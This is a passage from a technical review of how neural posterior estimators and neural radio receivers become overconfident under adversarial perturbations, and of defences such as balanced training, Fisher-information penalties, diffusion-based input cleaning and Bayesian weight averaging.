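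A low p-value in such a check is evidence of some error, but it does not measure the size of the error or show that the posterior is too narrow. In a smaller example from Delaunoy's thesis, four networks estimated gravity and air resistance from the time a feather takes to fall. For each of 1,000 simulated falls, a test ranked the true parameters among 100 draws from each network's posterior. The ranks should be spread evenly if the posterior is exact. The test rejected NPE (p = 0.00003) but not neural ratio estimation (NRE, p = 0.22), even though NPE was closer to the true posterior on average in D(P‖Q).

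Misspecification can cause far more overconfidence than limited training. In the experiments by O'Callaghan and colleagues described earlier, well-trained NPE had almost perfect average coverage when the simulator was correct, but was severely overconfident when the simulator was wrong. Large neural receivers probably resemble the well-trained case, since engineers can simulate as many signals as they like. Receivers that retrain on a handful of pilots, like those of Raviv and colleagues, are closer to the models trained on the smallest datasets in Delaunoy's study.

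### Balanced training

Delaunoy's main remedy adds a penalty to the training loss. It started with NRE, which trains a classifier to distinguish matched pairs, where the observation came from those parameters, from shuffled pairs, where it came from others. The ideal classifier gives a pair with parameters θ and observation x the probability

d(θ, x) = p(θ | x) / [p(θ | x) + p(θ)]

of being matched, so its output reveals the posterior. A classifier is balanced if

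(average of d over matched pairs) + (average of d over shuffled pairs) = 1.

The ideal classifier always satisfies this condition, so enforcing it does not rule out that classifier. Delaunoy and colleagues prove that a balanced classifier is, in a certain average sense, no more confident than the ideal one. The penalty is the squared deviation from 1, multiplied by a weight λ, which they usually set to 100. They later extended the penalty to NPE by computing d from the network's posterior.

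The table shows the effect of the penalty in a one-bit example. Both bit values are equally likely, the receiver's decision is right 90% of the time, and the network always assigns the same confidence to that decision. The third column gives the extra cross-entropy compared with assigning the correct 90%.

| Stated confidence | Sum of the two averages | Extra cross-entropy | Penalty at λ = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
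| 50% | 1.00 | 0.37 | 0 |
| 75% | 1.04 | 0.07 | 0.16 |
| 90% | 1.00 | 0 | 0 |
| 99% | 0.94 | 0.14 | 0.34 |

With cross-entropy alone, outputting 99% gives a lower loss than ignoring the signal and outputting 50%. The penalty reverses that order because it raises the loss for overconfidence but adds nothing for ignoring the signal.

On six of the problems, balanced NRE was conservative on average for every training-set size, while standard NRE was often overconfident, especially with few simulations. However, balanced NRE gave the true parameters a lower probability density, though the difference shrank as the training set grew. On a particle-physics problem with 1,024 simulations, the network went from overconfident to conservative when the weight λ reached about 25, and its posterior collapsed to the prior at values of about 1,000 and above.

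Balanced NPE was conservative on most of the five problems tested, but it was harder to train. With few simulations, it was difficult to train the networks to satisfy the balancing condition, though starting them close to the prior helped. Every method remained overconfident on Two Moons, an artificial problem whose posterior is two separate crescents. The theorems do not rule this out, because they concern averages of the classifier's output and do not guarantee coverage.

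Olischläger, Jedhoff and colleagues (2026) raise a more basic objection in *Mitigating Representation Gaps in Amortized Bayesian Inference with Auxiliary Supervision*. The prior itself is perfectly balanced and calibrated, so neither property distinguishes a good posterior from one that ignores the data, as in the 50% row of the table.

They also explain how a network can get stuck in that state. Many inference networks have one part that compresses the observation into a summary and another that turns the summary into a posterior. If some of the summary values contain nothing useful about a parameter, the second part learns to ignore them. Changing those values then no longer affects the output, so the training signal that could improve them almost vanishes. Olischläger and colleagues add a second loss that trains some of the summary values to predict the parameters directly. This closed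 the gap in all but one of their case studies. The added loss addresses lost information rather than false confidence, so it could complement a balance penalty.

Delaunoy's experiments did not include a radio receiver or an attack. The penalty would be easy to add to a neural receiver, because the receiver's LLRs provide the posterior for each bit. But like the cross-entropy, the penalty is an average over simulated signals. A network can keep the penalty low on those signals and still be confidently wrong on signals that an attacker has altered.

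### Outside the training data

Two networks that give the same outputs on every training signal have the same training loss, even if their outputs differ on other signals. A network's output on unfamiliar signals therefore depends on its architecture and on how its training happened to go.

Networks built only from linear layers and rectified linear units (ReLUs), a common architecture, behave predictably far from the data. A ReLU outputs its input if it is positive and zero otherwise, so such a network divides its input space into regions and is linear within each one. As an input grows in a fixed direction, it eventually enters a region that it never leaves. From there the LLR changes linearly, and the network's confidence approaches 100% unless the LLR is constant in that direction. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf proved a general version of this for classifiers in 2019.

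Growing confidence is not always wrong. For a bit sent as +1 or −1 in Gaussian noise, the correct LLR is 2y/σ², which also grows without limit. The trouble comes when the noise occasionally produces very large values. With Cauchy noise of scale 0.5, the correct LLR is

ln[(0.25 + (y + 1)²) / (0.25 + (y − 1)²)].

The true log-likelihood ratio (LLR) rises from 1.6 at y = 0.5 to 2.8 at y = 1, then falls to 0.4 at y = 10, because a value that extreme is almost equally unlikely under both hypotheses. A ReLU network trained only on samples between −1 and 1 could fit a straight line between y = 0.5 and y = 1 and extend it beyond the training range, which would give an LLR of about 25 at y = 10.

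A receiver can prevent this failure by clipping extreme samples or limiting the size of its LLRs. Rescaling each signal to a standard power also helps when the whole signal is too strong, but less when only a few samples are. However, unfamiliar signals can also have ordinary power. In Elnashar's tests, the public DeepRx model failed on signals that had ordinary power but an unfamiliar pilot layout.

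An adversarial perturbation is even less like the case that Hein and colleagues analysed. It can be weaker than the ordinary noise, so the attacked signal stays close to ordinary signals, but it moves the signal in a direction that random noise almost never takes. How far the LLRs can move over such a short distance depends on how steeply the network's output changes near its training data.

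## Sensitivity to small input changes and training that reduces it

A network's sensitivity at a given input is how much its estimated posterior changes when the input moves by a small δ. Gloeckler, Deistler and Macke (2023), in *Adversarial robustness of amortized Bayesian inference*, measure the change with the KL divergence

D( q(θ | x) ‖ q(θ | x + δ) ),

where q is the network's posterior, x is the observation and θ stands for the unknown bits or parameters. Both posteriors come from the network, so the calculation doesn't require the true one. A large value isn't necessarily an error, because a different signal sometimes justifies a different conclusion.

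### The worst direction

For small δ, we can expand the divergence in powers of δ. At δ = 0 the two posteriors are identical and the divergence is zero. It can never be negative, so this is its minimum and the first-order term vanishes. That leaves the second-order term:

When the input x changes by a small amount δ, the KL divergence between the network's posteriors q(θ | x) and q(θ | x + δ) is D ≈ ½ δᵀ I δ, where I is the average of g gᵀ over q(θ | x) and g = ∇ₓ ln q(θ | x).

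The vector g is the gradient of the log-probability of θ with respect to the input. The expansion gives the average second derivative of −ln q, which equals the average of g gᵀ because the probabilities add up to one at every x. The matrix I is the Fisher information with respect to the input. If an attacker must keep the norm of δ below ε, the most damaging δ points along the eigenvector of I with the largest eigenvalue λ, and the divergence it causes is about ½λε².

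For a single bit with log-likelihood ratio ℓ(x) and probability p, the matrix is

I = p(1 − p) · ∇ℓ ∇ℓᵀ.

In the earlier example of a bit sent N times, the LLR was 0.4 times the sum of the samples. Its slope is the same for every sample, so the only nonzero eigenvalue is 0.16 · N · p(1 − p), and a perturbation along its eigenvector adds the same amount to every sample. This is the constant offset that made the receiver confidently wrong. A random perturbation has on average 1/N of its energy in that direction, so at N = 1,000 it needs about 1,000 times the power to cause the same divergence. That receiver applied Bayes' rule exactly, so a network can have a large eigenvalue without being defective.

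### Saturated outputs

The approximation holds only close to x. For a binary output with log-odds 20x, p is one half at x = 0 and the information is 20² · 0.25 = 100. For a step of −0.1, the formula gives a divergence of 0.5, but the actual value is 0.43.

At x = 0.5 the log-odds are 10, p(1 − p) is about 0.000045, and the information is about 0.02. A step of −0.6 takes the log-odds from +10 to −2, which reverses the decision and gives the wrong value 88% probability. The formula gives a divergence of 0.003 for that step, but the actual divergence is 2.1. The information is small at x = 0.5 because the probability is already close to one, even though a nearby input reverses the decision.

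The slope of the log-odds is 20 at both points. For a receiver that passes LLRs to a decoder, this slope is a better warning than the Fisher information, although it is also a local measure and can miss a steep region nearby.

### A neural posterior estimator under attack

Gloeckler and colleagues carried out the closest study of false confidence in neural posterior estimation (NPE) under deliberate attack. They trained NPE on 100,000 simulations from each of six models, which the table describes. For the models with additive Gaussian noise, the last column compares the size of a medium-strength perturbation with the typical size of the noise, using the noise levels stated in the paper.

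| Task | Parameters | Observation | Perturbation ÷ noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear Gaussian model | 10 | 10 values | 3.3 |
| Epidemic | 2 | 50 infection counts | – |
| Predator and prey | 4 | 100 population densities | 0.4 |
| Single neuron | 7 | 200 voltages | 13 |
| Handwritten digits | 3 | 784 pixels | 0.2 |
| Epidemic on a map | 2 | 900 grid cells | – |

The attack used 200 steps of projected gradient descent (PGD) to search for the δ that most changed the network's posterior. Each step moves δ to increase the divergence, then shrinks it if it exceeds the limit. The limits ranged from 0.1 to 2 standard deviations of the simulated data, and the medium strength in the table is 1. Since the limit applies to the whole perturbation, a strength of 1 in the neuron task allows an average change of only about 7% of a standard deviation per voltage.

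Across 10,000 held-out observations per task, the attack at every strength changed the posterior more than a random perturbation of the same size did. The difference was several orders of magnitude on every task except the linear one. The linear model has only ten input values, so a random perturbation has a larger share of its energy in the worst direction.

A large change in the posterior could also mean that it became wider, which would be far less harmful, so Gloeckler and colleagues measured coverage. Under stronger attacks, the posteriors became overconfident around the wrong parameters, and their credible regions contained the true values too rarely. Random perturbations damaged coverage far less. An attack that directly lowered the probability of the true parameters also strongly affected coverage, but it requires knowing those parameters. The attacks on neural receivers by Saini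 and colleagues similarly require knowing the transmitted bits, because their objectives use them.

### The network or the true posterior

The shift in the network's posterior would be correct if the perturbation had moved the true posterior just as far. To check this, Gloeckler and colleagues computed reference posteriors for tasks with a usable likelihood. They used Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC), a slower method that draws samples using the likelihood, and compared 100 pairs of clean and attacked observations. On the digits, the true posterior hardly moved, while the network's moved a long way. This fits the table, where the perturbation is only a fifth as large as the noise. The predator-prey task gave a similar result.

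In the epidemic task, by contrast, some attacks produced a late rise in infections after the count had almost reached zero, which the simulator can't generate. The true posterior also changed substantially in these cases, so misspecification was part of the cause. But the network's outputs often looked arbitrary and didn't follow the true posterior's shift.

In the linear task, the exact posterior stays within the ½λε² limit. Networks trained on enough data stayed close to this limit, so most of their sensitivity was correct. Networks trained on few simulations often exceeded it.

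The attacks also differed between types of network trained on the same simulator, which is further evidence that they exploited the networks. Some of the vulnerable observations came from parameter regions with plenty of training data. The single neuron had no MCMC check, and its perturbation is 13 times the size of the noise, so the true posterior probably moved as well. However, simulations from the network's posterior matched neither the clean nor the attacked recording, while simulations from the original parameters would have stayed close to both.

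### The Fisher penalty

The main defence in the study penalizes input Fisher information during training. Each training step works as follows:

1. Take a batch of simulated parameters and observations, and compute the usual loss, the average of −ln q(θ | x).
2. For each observation, draw a few parameter values from the network's current posterior. The six main tasks used five.
3. For each draw, compute the gradient g of ln q with respect to the observation, square its entries and add them up. The average of these sums estimates the trace of I, which is the sum of its eigenvalues.
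4. Compute how the estimated trace changes with the network's weights, and combine this gradient with those from earlier steps to reduce random variation.
5. Multiply the result by a strength β, add it to the gradient of the usual loss, and update the weights.

No step requires an attack. The trace is never smaller than the largest eigenvalue, so keeping the trace low also limits sensitivity in the worst direction. The trace is also much easier to compute. In a test on the digits, training took five hours with the exact largest eigenvalue and less than two minutes with the estimated trace.

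Gloeckler and colleagues compared the penalty with two defences from image classification that, unlike the penalty, run an attack during training. Adversarial training replaces each observation with the nearby one that gives the true parameters the lowest probability. TRADES computes the usual loss on the clean observation and adds the divergence between the clean and attacked posteriors. The table gives average training times.

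| Training method | Attack during training | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Standard NPE | No | 60 s |
| Fisher penalty | No | 250 s |
| Adversarial training | Yes, 20 steps | 770 s |
| TRADES | Yes, 20 steps | 2,790 s |

All three defences greatly reduced the change that an attack could cause, and the Fisher penalty did about as well as the methods that need more computation. The similarity makes sense for small perturbations, where the extra term in TRADES is roughly ½λε² times its weight. *Adversarial Training Reduces Information and Improves Transferability* (2020) had already derived a link between adversarial training and a penalty on input Fisher information. Picot, Messina and colleagues (2021) penalized a related distance between a classifier's clean and attacked outputs in *Adversarial Robustness via Fisher-Rao Regularization*.

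### Robustness through wider posteriors

Networks trained with the Fisher penalty were underconfident. Even under fairly strong attacks, their posteriors often still covered the true parameters.

A one-parameter example shows how the penalty widens the network's posterior. Let θ have a standard normal prior, let x be θ plus noise with standard deviation 0.1, and let the network output a Gaussian with mean wx and standard deviation s. With unlimited training data and no penalty, the network learns the exact posterior, with w = 0.990 and s = 0.0995. With a penalty weight of β = 0.01, it learns w = 0.971 and s = 0.171. Its typical error on clean data rises only to 0.101, so its output standard deviation is about 70% too large.

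If an attacker shifts x by 0.3, the mean moves by 0.297 without the penalty and by 0.291 with it. These shifts are 3.0 and 1.7 stated standard deviations, respectively, so a typical 95% interval still contains the truth only with the penalty. In this example, the penalty protects coverage almost entirely by widening the posterior, and the point estimate is still wrong.

The exact posterior in this example has no unnecessary sensitivity, but a real network may have some, and removing it reduces accuracy less. Gloeckler and colleagues found a range of β over which robustness improved a lot while accuracy on clean data hardly changed. Beyond that range accuracy fell quickly, and with a very large β the network would return the prior regardless of the data.

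Applying the same penalty to LLRs could encourage overconfidence on saturated bits. With log-odds kx, the information at x = 0.5 rises from 0.02 to 0.66 when k falls from 20 to 10. If all the training signals were at ±0.5, the steeper, more confident network would therefore receive the smaller penalty. If they were spread evenly across the decision boundary, the average information would be proportional to k and the penalty would work as intended. Penalizing the squared slope of the LLR would work in both cases.

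Two defences that take less computation barely helped. An ensemble of ten networks was about as vulnerable as a single one. Training with random perturbations as large as a medium-strength attack improved robustness slightly, if at all. This may be because, as in the repeated-bit example, random perturbations put very little energy into the worst direction.

### The crab circuit and the strength of the test

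Gloeckler and colleagues also tested a model of the pyloric network, a circuit in the crab *Cancer borealis*. The model has 31 unknown parameters: eight membrane conductances for each of three neurons, and seven synapses. The inference network received three voltage traces of 800 points each. From 8 million simulations, they kept the 750,000 that produced physiologically plausible data.

Simulations from the standard network's posterior matched clean traces well. Under attack, the posterior changed sharply, its simulations no longer matched the traces, and its coverage showed that it was overconfident. The network trained with the Fisher penalty gave similar posteriors for the clean and attacked traces, and its simulations matched both. It was underconfident even under strong attacks. The data were simulated, so the result doesn't show how well the method works on recordings from real crabs.

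The attack adapted to the defence by maximizing the change in the defended network's own output. But it relied on gradients, which the Fisher penalty is designed to make small at the training points. As with the attacks through the LDPC decoder, small gradients could cause the attack to miss a damaging perturbation further away. Gloeckler and colleagues don't report results for a gradient-free search or for perturbations transferred from undefended networks, either of which would be a useful additional test.

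Follow-up work has focused on accidental mismatch. *Robust Amortized Bayesian Inference with Self-Consistency Losses on Unlabeled Data* (2025) describes the earlier approach as giving up some posterior accuracy for robustness, and proposes a training loss on unlabelled observations intended to avoid this trade-off. In *Minimum Distance Summaries for Robust Neural Posterior Estimation*, Khoo, Prangle and colleagues (2026) adjust the data summary given to the network at test time, without changing the trained network, so that the data predicted from the summary lie close to the observed data. Their distance measure limits the influence of outliers, and they report large gains in robustness with little extra overhead.

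*Generalization Certificates for Adversarially Robust Bayesian Linear Regression* (2025) addresses deliberate perturbations. It replaces the ordinary likelihood with a worst-case version and derives bounds on the loss for new data. Most of the results are for linear regression, so they don't carry over directly to a deep receiver.

### Adversarial training in communications

No one seems to have published a test of adversarial training on a neural receiver that passes LLRs to a decoder. Saini and colleagues tested only attacks, but their results suggest that it would be better to generate the training perturbations from the receiver's LLRs than through the whole decoder. Perturbations designed through the whole decoder were hardly more effective than random noise, so training on them would resemble the noise augmentation that barely helped NPE.

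*ROME* (2025) applies adversarial training to semantic communication, which aims to convey the meaning of data instead of every bit. It first trains a classifier without jamming, then retrains it against the most harmful jamming signal it can find within a given power range. It repeats this for different ranges and combines the resulting classifiers, which differ in robustness. The jamming adapts to the classifier during training, but the results don't cover LLRs because the classifier outputs a class.

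The attack by Bahramali and colleagues succeeded against a learned transmitter-receiver pair trained to resist attacks, which is direct evidence that an attacker can overcome this kind of defence in such systems.

Training on ordinary jamming, which isn't optimized against the receiver, is easier. In *Ultra-CAN* (2026), a neural receiver for drones recovered its link under localized jamming after retraining on data with random jamming in half the symbols.

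Defences that act only during training don't slow the finished receiver. This is an advantage over input cleaning, which has to run on every received signal.

### Cleaning the received signal

Input cleaning is meant to remove the perturbation before the receiver processes the signal. Recent versions use a diffusion model, a network trained to recover clean examples from noisy ones. *Positive-Incentive Noise Predictor for Adversarial Purification in Speaker Verification* (2026) describes DiffPure, an early image defence that adds noise to the input up to a chosen level and then removes it step by step. The added noise is intended to mask the perturbation so that the diffusion model removes both.

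*Robust Wireless Receivers Against Over-The-Air Attacks via Diffusion-driven Adaptation* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses a diffusion model to move the received signal toward values to which the model assigns higher probability. For Gaussian noise of variance s², the denoised signal minus the noisy one, divided by s², is the gradient of the log-density, so the denoiser gives the direction of the move. The method also combines several inferences from the receiver. Across a range of attacks, it reduced the bit error rate by an order of magnitude compared with baseline methods.

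The method needs no advance knowledge of the attack, but it may not withstand an attacker who knows about the cleaner and optimizes the perturbation through it. A tenfold reduction in bit errors also doesn't show whether the receiver is less confident in the errors that remain.

Denoising the input can make a receiver more confident in a wrong bit. Suppose the transmitter sends +1 or −1 with equal probability, the noise variance is 0.25, and an attack pushes a transmitted +1 to −0.1. The correct log-likelihood ratio (LLR) for −0.1 is −0.8, so the wrong bit has a probability of 69%. The ideal denoiser returns tanh(−0.1/0.25), or about −0.38. If the receiver treats this output as an ordinary received sample, its LLR becomes −3.0 and the probability of the wrong bit rises to 95%. Repeating the denoising moves the value almost to −1.

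A cleaner that works on the whole grid can correct such an error using pilots and neighbouring symbols, which the cleaner in the one-sample example doesn't have. But the example shows why a cleaner can't be judged on bit errors alone and why the LLRs after cleaning need a separate calibration test.

*A JiT-Based Denoising Defense Method Against Adversarial Examples* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests a related cleaner on a network that identifies 24 types of radio modulation. The cleaner learns from mixtures tx + (1 − t)ε, where x is a clean signal, ε is Gaussian noise and t runs from 0 for pure noise to 1 for a clean signal. In use, it takes the attacked signal, with no added noise, and a fixed t that sets how strongly it denoises. The table shows the classifier's accuracy in percent. PGD and AutoAttack could change each signal value by at most 0.1, and DeepFool took five steps.

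| Input | t = 0.70 | t = 0.85 | t = 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 37.7 | 70.0 | 80.4 |
| PGD | 39.0 | 42.3 | 37.9 |
| AutoAttack | 32.3 | 46.7 | 49.3 |
| DeepFool | 34.2 | 60.1 | 71.5 |

At t = 0.85, cleaning did better than adversarial training under every attack in the comparison. Under DeepFool, the adversarially trained classifier reached only 30.2% accuracy. Training the cleaner took 1.2 GPU-hours, compared with 14.7 for adversarial training. Even without an attack, however, strong denoising at t = 0.70 cut accuracy to less than half of what it was at t = 0.90.

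Liu and colleagues don't describe computing the attacks through the cleaner, and their results suggest that the attacks were not fully adapted to it. AutoAttack combines four attacks, including two improved forms of PGD, so it should do at least as much damage as plain PGD, but at t = 0.90 it did much less. At t = 0.70, accuracy was slightly higher under PGD than on clean signals. An attack shouldn't raise accuracy, because the attacker can always leave the signal unchanged, though different test samples could explain this small difference. If the attacks targeted only the classifier, the comparison is unfair to adversarial training, because its protection is inside the classifier and so was exposed to the attack.

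A common shortcut for attacking through a diffusion cleaner is to run the cleaner normally but compute gradients as if it left the input unchanged. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) found that this works reasonably well for simple filters but poorly for diffusion cleaners, which change even clean images considerably. A defence tested this way can therefore look stronger than it is. The study also found that cleaners rarely restore the original input and mostly smooth or redirect the perturbation. *Robust classification via a single diffusion model* applied the same kind of likelihood step as Wang and colleagues to images and tested it against strong adaptive attacks, and a receiver defence needs a similar test.

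### Calibration after adversarial training

Whether adversarial training also improves the calibration of image classifiers depends on which models are compared. Grabinski and colleagues reported an improvement in 2022, and *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) reproduced it with a similar set of models, in which the average expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.27 for standard models and 0.09 for robust ones. Across a broader and more varied set, however, *Beyond Accuracy* found that adversarial training made calibration worse.

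Underconfidence is probably part of the reason. Ledda and colleagues found it in most of the adversarially trained models they tested, as described in the section on calibration. Underconfidence can offset a model's existing overconfidence, but it can also worsen the calibration of a model that was already well calibrated. *Towards Calibration Enhanced Network by Inverse Adversarial Attack* (2025) argues that adversarial training mainly corrects confident mistakes and neglects correct predictions with too little confidence. In one example, a classifier still labeled a slightly perturbed photograph of a Samoyed correctly, but its confidence fell to 2.3%. The paper proposes adding such examples to the training data. A receiver could need these as well as examples that cause confident mistakes, because an attacker can also hurt the decoder by shrinking correct LLRs.

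Training can also target calibration directly. *Calibrating Uncertainty for Zero-Shot Adversarial CLIP* (2025) does this for CLIP, a model that matches images with text. Under AutoAttack, its method had the highest accuracy of those compared and a lower ECE than existing baselines. However, AutoAttack tries to change the predicted label rather than the confidence. Adversarial training gave only limited protection against the attacks on confidence that Obadinma and colleagues tested.

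## Whether uncertainty about the network's weights protects against attack

Adversarial training and the Fisher penalty each produce a single network that reacts less to small changes in its input. Another approach averages the outputs of many plausible networks. If the networks disagree about an attacked signal, the average has low confidence even when each network alone has high confidence.

### Averaging over plausible networks

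A Bayesian neural network draws J weight settings, w₁ to w_J, from its weight posterior, runs each on the received signal y, and averages the probabilities:

P(b | y) ≈ (1/J) · [P(b | y, w₁) + … + P(b | y, w_J)].

The draws can come from several methods. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC), given enough time, samples weight settings in proportion to their posterior probability. It is the standard of comparison, but Feng, Rudner and colleagues (2024) note in *Attacking Bayes* that it is practical only up to a few hundred thousand weights. Sionna's NeuralReceiver has 4.86 million weights. Variational inference fits a simple distribution to the weights, often an independent Gaussian for each weight. Dropout sampling leaves out randomly chosen parts of the network on every run. An ensemble averages several networks trained from different random starting points, without computing a weight posterior.

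Suppose a receiver must choose between two symbols. Four of its five networks give the wrong symbol a probability of 99%, and the fifth gives it 20%. The average is (4 × 0.99 + 0.20)/5, or about 83%. That corresponds to an LLR of size 1.6, compared with 4.6 for each confident network. Averaging the five LLRs instead would give 3.4, or 97%, so averaging the probabilities is better if the designer wants disagreement to lower the receiver's confidence.

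### Scarce data and channel noise

If all five networks gave the wrong symbol 83%, the average would be the same, but for a different reason. Feng and colleagues separate the two cases with an identity:

entropy of the average = average entropy of the networks + disagreement.

The disagreement term is the mutual information between the output and the weights. With four networks at 99% and one at 20%, the entropy of the averaged prediction is 0.45 nats, of which 0.14 is the networks' average entropy and 0.31 is disagreement. With all five at 83%, the disagreement is zero and each network's prediction has an entropy of 0.45 nats.

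Uncertainty shared by every network usually comes from channel noise, while disagreement between networks comes from scarce training data. The decoder can't distinguish the two, because it receives an LLR of magnitude 1.6 in both cases.

### Calibrating each module of a receiver

Averaging should help most in a receiver that retrains on a few pilots, because many different networks fit so little data. Raviv and colleagues tested this on DeepSIC, a receiver that separates the signals of four users in three rounds. In each round, one small network per user estimates that user's symbol from the received signal and the previous round's estimates for the other users. An overconfident mistake about one user therefore becomes an input to the other three users' networks in the next round.

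End-to-end Bayesian training draws weights for the whole receiver, runs all three rounds, and averages only the final outputs. The modular version that Raviv and colleagues propose averages five dropout draws inside every small network before passing the result on. It also trains one round at a time, so later networks learn from better-calibrated inputs.

On a fixed linear channel, with at most 384 pilots per block, the modular receiver needed up to 0.2 dB less signal than a conventionally trained one to reach the same symbol error rate with QPSK, and up to 1 dB less with 8-PSK. End-to-end Bayesian training did worse than conventional training on this channel. Raviv and colleagues explain that it calibrates the receiver's output but not the intermediate networks, so it gains reliability but loses accuracy. On a channel with saturating hardware, the end-to-end version did better than conventional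 training, and the modular version was best at most signal-to-noise ratios.

A test with a single round isolates the effect of calibration. The two Bayesian methods, which are identical in this case, made about as many symbol errors as conventional training, but their expected calibration error was lower and the decoder after them made fewer bit errors. With two or three rounds, the modular receiver improved on both symbol errors and calibration. Applying the same method to a learned belief-propagation decoder helped further. On a simulated indoor channel, the detector and the decoder each contributed up to 0.8 dB.

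The gains in detection grew with the signal-to-noise ratio. This fits the identity above, since scarce data accounts for more of the remaining uncertainty when the channel is less noisy. None of these tests included an attack. Raviv and colleagues warn that Bayesian learning may not improve reliability when the prior or the likelihood is wrong, and an attacker deliberately makes the likelihood wrong.

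### The argument for protection

The argument that averaging also protects against an attacker has three premises: attacked inputs are unlike the training data, plausible networks disagree about such inputs, and this disagreement lowers the averaged confidence.

The claim that attacked inputs are unlike the training data is only partly true of a receiver. In the simulations by Saini and colleagues, a perturbation at −10 dB raised the total received power by about 7%, so the attacked signal was unusual in the direction of the change but not in its size. In the repeated-bit example, a −1 under attack can have exactly the same distribution as a clean +1, in which case all networks that have learned the task well will output the same wrong bit.

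Disagreement between networks lowers confidence as a matter of arithmetic, and this can help even when the decision stays wrong. In the earlier decoding example, a correct bit with an LLR of +3 shared two of its three parity checks with wrong neighbours. If those neighbours have LLRs of −4.6, the bit ends the first round at about −0.3 and flips. If one network in five disagrees, the neighbours' LLRs are −1.6, and the bit ends the round at +2.5 and stays correct. If the attacker can also push the fifth network to 99% confidence in the wrong value, the LLRs return to −4.6 and the protection is lost.

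Everything therefore depends on whether the networks still disagree when the attacker optimizes against their average. A linear approximation shows what decides this. Suppose that near a given signal, each network's LLR has a slope of the same length, and that a share ρ of the squared length is common to all J networks while the rest points in unrelated directions. To shift the average LLR as far as it could shift one network's, the attacker needs

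1 / (ρ + (1 − ρ)/J)

times the power. With five networks and nothing in common, that is five times the power, or 7 dB. If half the squared slope is common, it is only 2.2 dB, and even an unlimited number of networks would cost the attacker no more than 3 dB.

Networks trained on the same data probably have much in common. Perturbations that Lei and colleagues designed for one neural decoder worked almost as well on another with a different architecture. In neural posterior estimation, an ensemble of ten networks was about as vulnerable as a single network. *Bayesian Low-Rank LeArning (Bella)* (2024) reports that full ensembles were only slightly more resistant to a one-step attack on images, and attributes the difference to the greater diversity of their weights.

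### Why the common part might vanish

*Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks to Gradient-Based Attacks* (Carbone, Laurenti and colleagues, 2020) gives a theoretical reason to expect more protection. It considers a very large network trained on unlimited data, with inputs that lie on a surface of lower dimension than the input space. Such a network has zero loss everywhere on the surface, so its loss can increase only in directions that lead off it. The data do not constrain the network's behaviour there. For every weight setting that gives the loss a slope off the surface, another fits the data equally well and gives the opposite slope. If the prior doesn't favour either, the two slopes cancel in the average over weights, and a gradient attack has no slope to follow.

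All three premises hold in the following small example. Suppose every training input has x₂ = 0 and the correct LLR is x₁. A network with LLR = x₁ + a·x₂ then fits the training data perfectly for any value of a. Suppose also that the only plausible values are a = +10 and a = −10. At x₁ = 3, an attacker who adds 0.5 to x₂ moves the two networks' LLRs to 8 and −2. A receiver using only the network with a = −10 would be 88% confident in the wrong bit, while averaging the two networks' probabilities gives the right bit a probability of 56%.

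Bortolussi, Carbone and colleagues (2022) strengthened the theory in *On the Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks to Adversarial Attacks*. Their argument relies on an infinitely wide Bayesian network behaving like a Gaussian process, whose average prediction is a weighted sum of similarities between the new input and the training inputs. If the inputs lie on a flat surface, a small step at right angles to it changes none of the similarities to first order, so the average prediction has no slope in that direction. This holds for training sets of any size, but it requires the exact weight posterior and concerns only the average slope. The slopes of individual networks vary, and a larger step can still change the prediction.

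The theory gives little reason to expect that weight uncertainty will protect a receiver. Noise reaches every cell of the received grid, so the training signals fill the whole input space and no direction leads off the data. Noise also makes some bits impossible to decide, which rules out the zero loss that Carbone and colleagues assume. The training data do constrain the network in the directions that matter in a receiver, such as a common shift of all the samples.

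### How the first tests went wrong

Carbone and colleagues also experimented on small images. Their network trained with HMC classified 97.0% of handwritten digits correctly under a PGD attack, about as many as without an attack. Random changes of the same size reduced accuracy to 85.0%. Random changes also lowered accuracy more than PGD did in two of the other three combinations of dataset and training method.

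Carbone and colleagues took this as a sign that the gradients had cancelled. It is also a sign of gradient masking, because a working attack should do at least as much damage as a random one.

Feng and colleagues examined the code and found three errors:

- The attack averaged the gradients of the individual networks' losses, when it should have used the gradient of the averaged prediction's loss. The average loss can rise without much effect on the prediction. If one network in five lowers its probability for the right class from 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 billion, the average loss rises by 3.7, but the averaged probability falls by only 0.002.
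- The code applied softmax, the step that turns scores into probabilities, twice. With ten classes, a prediction made with certainty then looks like one made with 23% confidence, which weakens the attack.
- Very large scores before the softmax caused numerical overflow, so the gradient was zero for many images.

After corrections, PGD reduced the HMC network's accuracy from 95.9% to 2.2%, and a variational inference network's from 97.4% to 0.07%. These figures are not directly comparable with the original ones, because the new attack could change each pixel by up to 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, while the old one was limited to 0.1. But when Feng and colleagues attacked their own networks with a range of smaller perturbations, the Bayesian networks still had no significant advantage over ordinary ones.

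Bortolussi and colleagues had also reported that Bayesian networks resisted attacks that use no gradients. That result doesn't show that the networks are robust, since a defence has to withstand every attack within the size limit.

### Prediction and detection under a stronger attack

Feng and colleagues then trained new networks with four Bayesian methods. They tested whether the averaged prediction stayed correct under attack and, when it was wrong, whether it was uncertain enough for the system to reject it.

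The rejection test mixes equal numbers of clean and attacked images, discards the most uncertain predictions in steps, and averages the accuracy on the images that remain. If the network classifies every clean image correctly and every attacked one incorrectly, a perfect detector scores 87.5, random rejection scores 50, and a detector that rejects all the clean images before any attacked ones scores 12.5. The strongest attack, PGD+, takes 40 steps to change the prediction and another 40 to lower the uncertainty, within the same size limit.

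The table shows the results for handwritten digits. The "one step" attack takes a single gradient step and leaves some images correctly classified, so scores in that column can exceed 87.5.

| Method | Accuracy, clean | Accuracy, PGD | Detection, one step | Detection, PGD+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HMC | 99.3 | 0.6 | 86.7 | 60.2 |
| Dropout sampling | 99.4 | 0.5 | 83.3 | 27.3 |
| Variational, independent weights | 99.2 | 0.6 | 75.0 | 20.3 |
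| Variational, over functions | 99.3 | 0.6 | 88.5 | 17.5 |
| Ordinary network | 99.3 | 1.1 | – | – |

None of the four Bayesian methods kept its predictions correct under attack, and the ordinary network did marginally better than all of them. Since each Bayesian prediction averages 100 draws of the weights, a single perturbation must have caused errors in many plausible networks at once. This is direct evidence against the premise that plausible networks disagree on attacked inputs.

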